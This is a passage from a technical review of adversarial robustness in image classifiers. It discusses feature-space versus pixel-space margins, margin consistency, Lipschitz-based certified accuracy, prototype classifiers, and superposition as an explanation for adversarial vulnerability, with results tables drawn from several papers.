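Adversarial training limits how far attacks move the features. Su and colleagues trained a network this way until it classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with and without the attack. The features of the unmodified images collapsed as before, and those of the attacked images did too, although they stayed more scattered around their class means. The two sets of class means coincided, so a nearest-mean rule based on these features was also robust on the training images.

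The agreement took time to develop. Early in training, the features had not yet formed clear clusters, and the attacks moved them little. As the clusters formed, the attacks succeeded more often and the angle between the clean and attacked means grew. The angle then shrank towards zero as the network learned to resist the attacks.

Little of this carried over to test images. Robust accuracy on them was below 40%, and their features did not form the even arrangement under attack. Even without an attack, their features were farther from collapse than in networks with standard training.

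Bai and colleagues found animals and vehicles in separate groups in an adversarially trained network, which seems to conflict with evenly spaced class means. The length of training may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues found that networks relied less on features shared between classes late in adversarial training, while robust accuracy on test images declined. If the even spacing also develops during that stage, it is a sign of overfitting rather than a source of robustness. Su and colleagues' test results fit this interpretation, since robust accuracy recovered somewhat near the end of adversarial training as the test features moved further from the even arrangement.

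Su and colleagues' results with TRADES show that a network can be robust without collapse. Both parts of the TRADES loss approached zero, and the method fitted the training data as well as adversarial training did. But the measured spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, was about ten times larger than under adversarial training, and the class means never approached equal angles. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Su and colleagues do not establish why TRADES behaves differently.

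It also helps to reconcile the jumps between classes with the class-by-class evidence from Lee and colleagues, who found that classes with closer neighbours tended to be less robust. They measured those distances in TRADES networks, where the class means are not evenly spaced and training has limited how far attacks can move the features, so differences in distance can affect robustness.

Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that adversarial training also moves the class means closer together, and that larger perturbation budgets move them closer still. They observed this across a wide range of networks and datasets and gave a theoretical explanation.

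A network can become more robust even as its class means move closer together, if its stretch falls by a larger factor than the distances between them. For example, if adversarial training halved the distance between two class means but cut the stretch from 300 to 10, the guaranteed input margin of an image at its class mean would rise fifteenfold.

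## When feature distance predicts pixel distance

Reducing a network's stretch improves the guarantee for every image, but it doesn't identify the most exposed images. We can use feature margins to identify them only if the images near a boundary in feature space are also near it in pixel space. This doesn't work in a fully collapsed network, because all training images of a class have the same features and so the same feature margin. Other networks keep some spread, so researchers can measure the feature and pixel margins of the same images and compare how they rank them.

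### The same order in both spaces

Ngnawé and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 and called the property they were looking for margin consistency. A network has it if, for any two images x₁ and x₂,

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when logit margin of x₁ ≤ logit margin of x₂

The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. It ranks images in the same order as the feature margin if the weight vectors of the last layer are all equally far apart. In the tested networks, these distances were close enough to equal that replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin changed the correlations by at most 0.04.

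They proved that a network is margin-consistent exactly when the logit margin can identify vulnerable images perfectly, meaning that every perturbation budget has a cut-off such that an attack can flip all the images at or below it and none above it. If logit margin and input margin rank the images in the same order, the cut-off is the logit margin of the flippable image with the largest input margin. If the margins rank two images in opposite orders, some budget lets an attack flip only the one with the larger logit margin. Any cut-off that catches this image also wrongly catches the other.

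Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the network multiplies distances by the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the boundary. The input margin is then the feature margin divided by that factor. This also requires that some image has the features of the nearest boundary point in feature space. The explanation is a hypothesis, but their measurements fit it. When an image had a larger input margin, its features moved farther on the way to the nearest adversarial example, and its logit margin also tended to be larger.

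### Four images with unequal stretch

An upper limit on the stretch is not enough for margin consistency. Suppose four images have feature margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the local stretch of each is its feature margin divided by its input margin.

| Image | Feature margin | Input margin if local stretch is always 10 | Unequal local stretch | Resulting input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 |
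| B | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.10 |

Feature margins and pixel margins rank the images in the same order when the stretch is equal, but in this example unequal stretch reverses the order. Image D is then the easiest to flip, although it lies farthest from the boundary in feature space. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.12 could flip only D, while a warning system based on feature margins would flag A first.

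If 40 is the largest stretch anywhere in the network, the basic inequality guarantees that the four images have input margins of at least 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. These bounds are correct, but ranking the images by them gives the wrong order.

The order holds as long as the stretch varies less than the feature margins do. Image C has three times the feature margin of image A, so it is harder to flip if its local stretch is less than three times that of image A. Likewise, if truck images typically have three times the feature margin of cat images, they are less exposed unless the network stretches distances more than three times as much around trucks as around cats.

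### The test on robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all trained to resist L∞ perturbations. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the input margin with the AutoAttack attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that the network classified correctly and that had an estimated margin above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

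They compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs ranked the same way in both orders minus the share ranked in opposite ways. A value of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are ranked the same way.

They then used the logit margin to pick out the images an attack could flip at 8/255. The table's third column gives the probability that a randomly chosen flippable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one; guessing would give 50%. For the last column, they set the cut-off to catch 95% of the flippable images and counted how many robust images it also caught.

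| Networks | Rank correlation | Flippable image has the smaller margin | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% |
| All 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% |
| First CIFAR-10 exception | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| Second CIFAR-10 exception | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |

The correlation between an image's distance to a boundary in feature space and its distance in pixels was between 0.66 and 0.80 in ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 perturbations, and between 0.63 and 0.78 in five robust ImageNet networks. So in most of these networks, images closer to a boundary in feature space were usually closer to it in pixels.

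The link is strong enough to save computation. The researchers attacked only 500 images to find the right cut-off, then used logit margins to estimate a network's robust accuracy on the whole test set fairly accurately. This did not work for the two exceptions.

They also compared the classes within one strongly consistent CIFAR-10 network. The differences between classes in input margin also appeared in the logit margins, and the two margins were strongly correlated within every class. This supports the idea that, in such networks, a class whose images lie close to a boundary in feature space is more exposed to adversarial perturbations. It doesn't show whether the images lie close to the boundary because other classes are nearby or because the class itself is widely spread.

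### Why standard networks are a poor test

All of these networks were trained for robustness. The same test would tell us little about standard CIFAR-10 networks, because an attack at 8/255 can change the predicted class of almost all their images. With almost no robust images to distinguish from the vulnerable ones, a rule that flagged every image as vulnerable would look nearly perfect.

A much smaller budget would restore the two groups, and researchers could still rank the tiny input margins and check whether that order matches the order of distances in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues did not do this, so we can't tell from their results whether closeness in feature space explains which images are most vulnerable in standard networks, let alone why nearly all of them are vulnerable.

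### The two exceptions

Both exceptions come from training methods that try to enlarge input margins directly. One is MMA, from 2020, and the other is a 2023 method that uses the movement of the decision boundary during training. These methods might push an image away from the boundary in pixels without raising its logit margin to match. That can't fully explain the exceptions, though, because an MMA network trained against L2 perturbations had a correlation of 0.66.

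Weak consistency doesn't imply weak robustness either. The second exception had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, higher than all but two of the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks.

To repair the ranking, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict an image's input margin from its features, using 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated with attacks. Ranking test images by the predicted margin raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for the first exception and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the second. The share of robust images wrongly flagged fell from 83% to 51% for the first and to 33% for the second.

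The features of these two networks therefore contain information about pixel distance that the logit margin lacks. The repair improves only the warning. It doesn't change the classifier, so the images are as easy to flip as before.

### Turning a margin into a guarantee

Even a strong correlation between feature distance and pixel distance may not hold for a particular image. A known limit on how much the network stretches distances guarantees every image a minimum input margin against any attack, including those invented later.

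In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual images. For each rival class, they divide the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit by the steepest slope of that gap near the image. If the gap is 6 and can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least 2 units.

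They also proposed penalizing these slopes during training, a method they called Cross-Lipschitz regularization, and reported better robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. However, Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the guarantee for neural networks covers only those with a single hidden layer.

Tsuzuku and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks in 2018 by using the stretch of the whole network. If L is the stretch from pixels to logits, then

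guaranteed input margin = logit margin / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the correct class's logit and raise another class's at the same time. If the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance of 1, the gap between the two logits can shrink by up to √2.

Lipschitz-margin training builds this formula into the loss. The user first chooses c, the input margin the network should guarantee. At each training step, the method estimates L and adds √2 · c · L to every wrong logit, so the correct logit has to exceed every wrong one by at least that much.

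Suppose L is 3 and c is 0.5, so the handicap is about 2.1. An image with a correct logit of 9 and a rival logit of 7.5 counts as misclassified, because adding the handicap raises the rival to 9.6. Training can correct this by widening the gap between the logits or by lowering L. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't help, since the handicap also grows tenfold.

On a small MNIST network, this training raised the median guarantee from 0.012 to 1.02, larger than the typical perturbation that fooled the ordinarily trained network. After this training, attacks found perturbations only about 1.7 times as large as the guaranteed minimum.

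The results were weaker for a larger network trained on photographs of house numbers. Its median guarantee was only about 0.029. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, but accuracy under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%.

Parseval networks, an earlier defence that also limits the stretch, reached only 18% in that comparison. They constrain the main weight layers but not batch normalization, which rescales the features between layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that batch normalization cancelled the constraint. A defence has to limit the stretch of every step, because any step without a limit can undo the effect of the others.

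### Layers with a stretch of one

Newer methods fix the limit before training starts. If every layer has a stretch of at most 1, so does the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. Many of them use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

The review compares a network of this kind with an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet has a logit margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 removes it. The network with limited stretch guarantees an input margin of about 0.24. By the formula above, its logit margin must be about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, even though its boundary is more than three times as far from the image.

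A small stretch helps only if the network also separates the classes by a margin. A network that gives every image the same output has a stretch of zero but can't classify anything. Networks with a stretch of 1 therefore still need a loss that widens the gaps between logits, and Brau and colleagues note that without one, these networks' guarantees are close to zero. One such loss, EMMA, requires a large margin over the runner-up class rather than the same margin over every class.

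Some two-class networks are trained so that their score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary. Where this holds, the score equals the pixel distance to the boundary, so the guarantee is exact and the network is margin-consistent in that region. A network whose stretch is at most 1 can still have slopes well below 1 in some places and so rank its images wrongly, as in the four-image example.

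### Prototypes in a limited feature space

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues applied the idea to their prototype classifier, which has one prototype per class and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest in feature space. The prototypes are images, so a person can look at them to understand a decision.

Training has two stages. The first trains a small feature extractor together with an ordinary linear last layer. For each training image x, it adds random noise to make a neighbour y and includes the penalty

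max(0, ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²)

where h gives the features. The penalty is zero if the features of the two images are no more than L times as far apart as the images themselves. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032. The second stage freezes the feature extractor and adjusts the prototypes, each of which starts as a random training image of its class.

The classifier's feature margin is at least

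½ · (distance to the nearest wrong prototype − distance to the nearest correct prototype)

with both distances measured in features. In the earlier example with two means 10 apart, now taken as prototypes, this formula gives the exact feature margin of 3 for an image that lies 2 from the correct one in the direction of the other. For an image that lies 2 away at right angles, it gives 4.1, although the boundary is 5 away. So the value is quick to compute and never too large.

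Dividing it by L would give a guaranteed input margin if the network's stretch always stayed below L. But the penalty only discourages violations. By the end of training, the network exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 0.081, about two and a half times the target. These pairs differ only by random noise, so the worst-case stretch is probably much larger. Khan and colleagues therefore report no certified accuracy and describe their results as empirical.

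The table compares the prototype classifier with and without the penalty. The perturbation sizes are the average L2 lengths an attack needed to change the prediction.

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Perturbation without penalty | Perturbation with penalty | Pairs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 | 95% |
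| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 | 55% |

The penalty clearly helped only on MNIST, where the network mostly stayed within the limit. There, the classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.2, while every version without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 the penalty did not lengthen the perturbations, and on Imagenette the small gain was within the variation between training runs. The theory predicts this pattern, although the datasets also differ in many other ways.

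Stricter enforcement lowers accuracy on photographs. When Khan and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, the share of CIFAR-10 pairs over the limit fell from 95% to 40%, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 30.7%. Choosing a smaller L has a limited effect because it also shrinks the distances between the prototypes.

The robustness figures may be too high, because Khan and colleagues used only one random start for each attack and did not run AutoAttack. They also warn of a mistake they made in early tests, when they left the stretch penalty in the loss that the attack maximizes. This weakened the attack and made the network look more robust than it was.

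### Certified accuracy in 2026

For networks with built-in limits, researchers can report certified accuracy, which a better attack can't lower. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the guarantee covers a stated distance.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest values so far for most of the standard tests. Its network keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and mixes information across the image by shifting some features sideways or up and down, which doesn't change distances. The paper compares this network with earlier designs that also limit the stretch to 1, including Cayley layers (2021), AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). The distances are measured in L2 on CIFAR-10.

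| Network | Unmodified images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Prototypes with the stretch penalty | 76.5% | none | none | none |

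The prototype classifier is less accurate than LipNeXt on unmodified images and has no guaranteed margin. Its average perturbation of 0.194 comes from an attack, so the true margins may be smaller. LipNeXt guarantees a margin of at least 0.14 for 73% of test images. Khan and colleagues used a small network to isolate the effect of the penalty, so part of the difference in accuracy comes from the network's size.

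Some older prototype classifiers do have certificates. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier by Voráček and Hein with 80.3% accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certificate measures perturbations with a perceptual metric, which estimates how different two images look, so these figures are not comparable with the L2 results in the table.

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Hu and colleagues note that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, while LipNeXt needs one. Randomized smoothing also relies on limited stretch. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging over the noise limits how fast the smoothed classifier's probabilities, suitably rescaled, can change, however steep the original network is.

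Certified accuracy is still well below the robust accuracy measured with attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested against L2 perturbations had a robust accuracy of 83.7% at a distance of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% of images at the smaller distance of 0.42. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, certifies 41.2% of images at a distance of 0.14. A version trained for larger perturbations certifies 22.4% at a distance of 1.

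A certificate also depends on calculating the stretch correctly. A common method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the stretch and overstates the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a test that exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier declared a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although researchers found many adversarial examples within that distance.

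In the CIFAR-10 sample described earlier, the classes lie far enough apart in pixel space to allow margins of up to 1.8, so the pixel distances between classes don't explain why the certified margins on CIFAR-10 are so small.

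## Classes packed into too few dimensions

In most of the networks described so far, training determined both the distance between classes and the stretch. Researchers can also force classes together by giving a network fewer feature dimensions than it needs to keep them apart. If closeness in feature space causes vulnerability, robustness should fall as the number of dimensions decreases.

### Overlapping directions

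Many researchers assume that a network represents each concept, such as "has wheels" or "is a cat", as a direction in feature space. An image's feature vector h is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the image shows the concept:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

(Papers on this subject call the concepts "features". Here, features are still the network's internal numbers.)

In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. To find out how strongly an image shows concept j, the network takes the dot product of h with v_j. If every direction has length 1, the result is

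v_j·h = a_j + (sum over all other concepts i of a_i × v_j·v_i)

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other concepts. Interference does little harm when most concepts are absent from most images, because most of the terms are then zero. But an attacker can make an image that slightly activates many concepts at once. If 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 1, as much as a real cat might.

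Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found this effect in small artificial networks. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts per dimension.

Classes are crowded in some ordinary networks too. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 features, so its class vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The same design trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to fit into 512 dimensions.

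### Three classes in two dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a task that let them control the crowding exactly. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each number counts as evidence for one of k classes. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the list into m features, where m is less than k, then computes a logit for each class.

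The best attack follows from the class vectors. Suppose each class has one input, and input i adds x_i times the vector v_i to the features. In the trained networks, the last layer's weight vector for each class was approximately the same v_i. If an attacker changes the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the logit of class B gains on the logit of class A by

δ₁ × v₁·(v_B − v_A) + δ₂ × v₂·(v_B − v_A) + …

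For a perturbation of a given L2 length, this sum is largest when each δ_i is proportional to v_i·(v_B − v_A). The best attack therefore changes every input whose class vector overlaps more with one of the two classes than with the other, including inputs that are evidence for neither.

This example has three classes in two dimensions and an input with evidence of 0.5 for class 1 and none for the others. In one network, the class vectors are 120 degrees apart. In a second, crowded network, they are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), so classes 1 and 3 lie close together. The table shows the smallest change that makes class 3 tie with class 1.

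| | Evenly spaced | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the vectors of classes 1 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Change to the evidence for class 1 | −0.25 | −0.045 |
| Change to the evidence for class 2 | 0 | +0.136 |
| Change to the evidence for class 3 | +0.25 | +0.045 |
| Input margin | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Feature margin | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Feature margin divided by input margin | 1.22 | 1.05 |

In the crowded network, the most effective way to make the input look like class 3 is mostly to add evidence for class 2. After the attack, the input still has ten times as much evidence for class 1 as for class 3. The evenly spaced network changes its answer only when the correct answer also changes. Closeness is the cause here, because the feature margin falls by almost two thirds while the stretch towards the boundary falls slightly.

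The evenly spaced vectors overlap as well, with a dot product of −0.5 for each pair, but this does no harm. Evidence for class 2 lowers the logits of classes 1 and 3 equally, so it cancels out when we compare them. The same holds for m + 1 evenly spaced classes in m dimensions, so ten classes fit into nine dimensions without any interference that an attacker could use. (Su and colleagues' collapsed networks had this arrangement and still failed, because of the layers before it.)

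Stevinson and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this. With three classes in two dimensions, their networks made almost no errors, regardless of how many inputs were non-zero. With four classes, accuracy was 67% when every input was non-zero and rose to nearly 100% when almost all were zero.

### Testing the predicted attack

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks at each of three sizes and attacked them with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.2. The average cosine similarity between each successful perturbation and the predicted one was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0.00.

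This close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The predicted perturbation is the direction in which the logit gap changes fastest, and PGD is designed to follow that direction. In a linear network, the predicted perturbation and the one PGD finds should therefore agree whether or not the classes overlap.

Changing the amount of overlap gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class vectors at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attacks at each budget produced no adversarial examples. An attack in this task succeeds only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the correct class. A network with perpendicular class vectors changes its prediction only when the correct class changes, so no attack could succeed. In another test, the researchers forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others.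 Attacks between two of the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

They also kept the number of dimensions at two and added classes. In the table, "correlated" means that evidence for different classes tended to occur together. The perturbation budget is 0.1.

| Classes in two dimensions | Accuracy, independent evidence | Robust accuracy, independent evidence | Accuracy, correlated evidence | Robust accuracy, correlated evidence |
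|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 88.1% | 100% | 88.7% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 75.4% | 97.7% | 45.6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 34.8% |

With independent evidence, going from two classes to eight hardly reduced the networks' accuracy on unmodified inputs, but it reduced their robust accuracy by almost half. The networks all had the same width, so the drop can't be due to a smaller network. It can't be due to the number of classes alone either, because this task has no adversarial examples when the class vectors are perpendicular, however many classes there are.

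### Why attacks carry over to other networks

An attack built for one network often fools another trained separately. Superposition could explain this, because the best perturbation depends only on the dot products between class vectors. If one network's class vectors are a rotated copy of another's, the dot products are the same, and so is the best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing the correlations in the data. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. The rate was 33% when classes were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlations extended across all the classes. For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the networks' arrangements was 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 for the same three kinds of data.

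Correlations in the data therefore determine which classes are neighbours, and so which attacks work. The experiment shows that a shared arrangement of classes is enough for attacks to transfer between models. Image classifiers may also be vulnerable to the same attacks for other reasons, such as relying on the same patterns Ilyas and colleagues found.

### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues ran their image experiments on vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final scores. Its width was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 times the number of classes, so the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had to fit into 20, 30, 50 or 100 dimensions. They also used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For STL-10, however, an appendix lists a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer.

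They measured how the shift in features lined up with the class vectors, and reported that successful attacks on these networks had the structure their theory predicts. Some of this alignment would appear even without crowding, because any attack that changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog" has to raise the "dog" logit relative to the "cat" logit, so the features must move at least partly along the difference between those two class vectors.

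The paper reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a more direct test. An earlier version describes a different experiment, in which the researchers trained a smaller transformer without a bottleneck, froze it, and then trained only a bottleneck on top. The table shows both experiments. Its last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under PGD at two L∞ budgets.

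| Width of the bottleneck | Whole network trained: robust accuracy | Frozen network: accuracy on unmodified images | Frozen network: still correct at 0.01 | Frozen network: still correct at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5% | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% |

When the researchers trained the whole network, reducing the width of the last layer fivefold lowered robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Even at a width of ten, which left room for every class, the network misclassified about 86% of the attacked images. Crowding in the last layer can explain only a small part of those errors.

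The frozen network shows a larger effect at the smaller budget. The experiment is also cleaner because the layers before the bottleneck were identical at every width, so they stretched each perturbation by the same amount. When Stevinson and colleagues fed perturbations built for a bottlenecked network into the original one, the logits shifted in a similar way but the predictions didn't change. This suggests that the bottleneck caused additional errors by bringing the decision boundaries closer, not by enlarging the perturbation.

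But narrowing the bottleneck from ten dimensions to two also discarded information, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by 27 points. At the 0.01 budget, robust accuracy over all images fell from about 66% to about 33%, so most of that loss was present without an attack. Many of the images still classified correctly were probably close to a decision boundary.

Stevinson and colleagues didn't report attack success rates for individual pairs of classes, so their results don't show whether the most crowded pairs were the easiest to attack. They did find that networks placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, near each other in the bottleneck. This grouping disappeared when they started from a transformer that was pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs and classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The classes were then about equally spaced, and their order varied between runs. The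 researchers concluded that the grouping reflects which classes a network confuses. As with the distances that Lee and colleagues measured, closeness may therefore be partly a result of the network's difficulty in telling classes apart, rather than the cause of it.

Stevinson and colleagues also studied networks without an inserted bottleneck. In these, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the features effectively used. They argue that this reduction is enough to produce superposition and the vulnerability that comes with it.

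### Vulnerable without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The earlier version of their paper includes a network that is vulnerable without superposition. They trained it to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It learned to represent each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others.

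The network answered every test question correctly, but a perturbation of length 0.17 was enough to change its answer for the input 0 + 0. The attacks consisted of waves at the frequencies the network had learned, and they never worked on networks that had learned other frequencies. The researchers could use these frequencies to write down an attack of length 0.22 without using gradients. Training with robustness guarantees raised the perturbation size needed, but stronger attacks still succeeded in the same way.

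### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They ran three experiments, two on artificial networks and one on ResNet18.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 artificial networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, using data in which the concepts ranged from always present to mostly absent. As concepts became rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when the concepts formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of the concepts therefore matters as well as their number per dimension, as it did with three evenly spaced classes.

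The second experiment tested the opposite causal direction, from robustness to superposition. Adversarial training made the artificial networks more robust and reduced the number of concepts per dimension. In one pair of networks, it roughly halved the average interference between concepts. The trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition.

No one can list the concepts inside a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in their third experiment. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. They reasoned that more superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. They compared an ImageNet network trained without attacks to networks trained against attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5, and the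 activations of the more robust networks were consistently easier to rebuild.

They also counted the active directions. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 were active for unmodified images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, as we would expect if attacks activate many interfering concepts at once. The single-step FGSM attack barely raised the average there, to 128.

The easier reconstruction may have another cause, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail that small perturbations can change, and activations with less detail may be easier to reconstruct even if their directions overlap just as much. There is also some doubt about which network they measured. They report widths of 256 to 2,048 for the four stages, which match a ResNet-50, while a ResNet18 ends with 512 features. They acknowledge that they could not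 change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they counted the directions and gave less weight to those the network rarely uses. If p_i is direction i's share of all activation, the effective number of directions is

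F = exp(−sum of p_i × ln p_i)

Four equally used directions give F = 4, while four directions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F of about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

Adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two on simple two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. F tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrower ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the deeper ones, where the classes separate. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, it should not have risen so much in a network that became more robust.

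The two results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds directions as a defence, while one that is short of capacity has to drop some. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes would have little spare capacity. Either way, we cannot tell how robust a network is from the amount of superposition alone.

### What else a bottleneck changes

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes how squeezing a network into fewer dimensions can also make it stretch distances more. A layer's weight matrix stretches distances by different factors in different directions, and the squares of these factors add up to the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 4, a layer that treats four directions equally has a factor of 1 in each, while a layer that puts everything into one direction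 has a factor of 2 there. The second layer is more exposed because an attacker needs only the direction with the largest factor.

To test this, the researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added a penalty that pushed the layer to concentrate on a few directions, and rescaled the layer's weights at every step to keep the sum of their squares fixed. As the penalty increased, robust accuracy fell steeply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and moved the features farther relative to their original length. In another set of networks, the researchers varied the number of directions directly. An upper bound based on the stretch had a correlation of 0.947 with the damage attacks did.

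The same pattern appeared in larger networks on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and it persisted under adversarial training. Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Scaling up all the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not with universal perturbations.

Barsbey and Tolga Birdal co-wrote both papers, which together propose two ways a bottleneck can lower the guaranteed input margin. It can reduce the feature margin, and it can increase the stretch. In the synthetic task, where we can calculate everything, crowding alone is enough to lower that margin. With the frozen transformer, the stretch of the earlier layers could not change, so crowding is the likelier explanation for the additional errors. When the researchers trained the whole transformer with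 its bottleneck, every layer could adapt, so even the small loss of 2.3 points may not be due to crowding alone. Weight decay is harder still to interpret because it leaves fewer dimensions for the classes and can concentrate the stretch in those that remain, but it also shrinks the weights, which lowers the stretch.

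## The size of a class's region as a rival explanation

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli attribute adversarial exposure mainly to the size of each class's region in pixel space, rather than to classes crowding together in feature space. They argue that a standard network assigns so much of pixel space to every class that any image lies close to the regions of all the other classes.

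### Everything a network calls a cat

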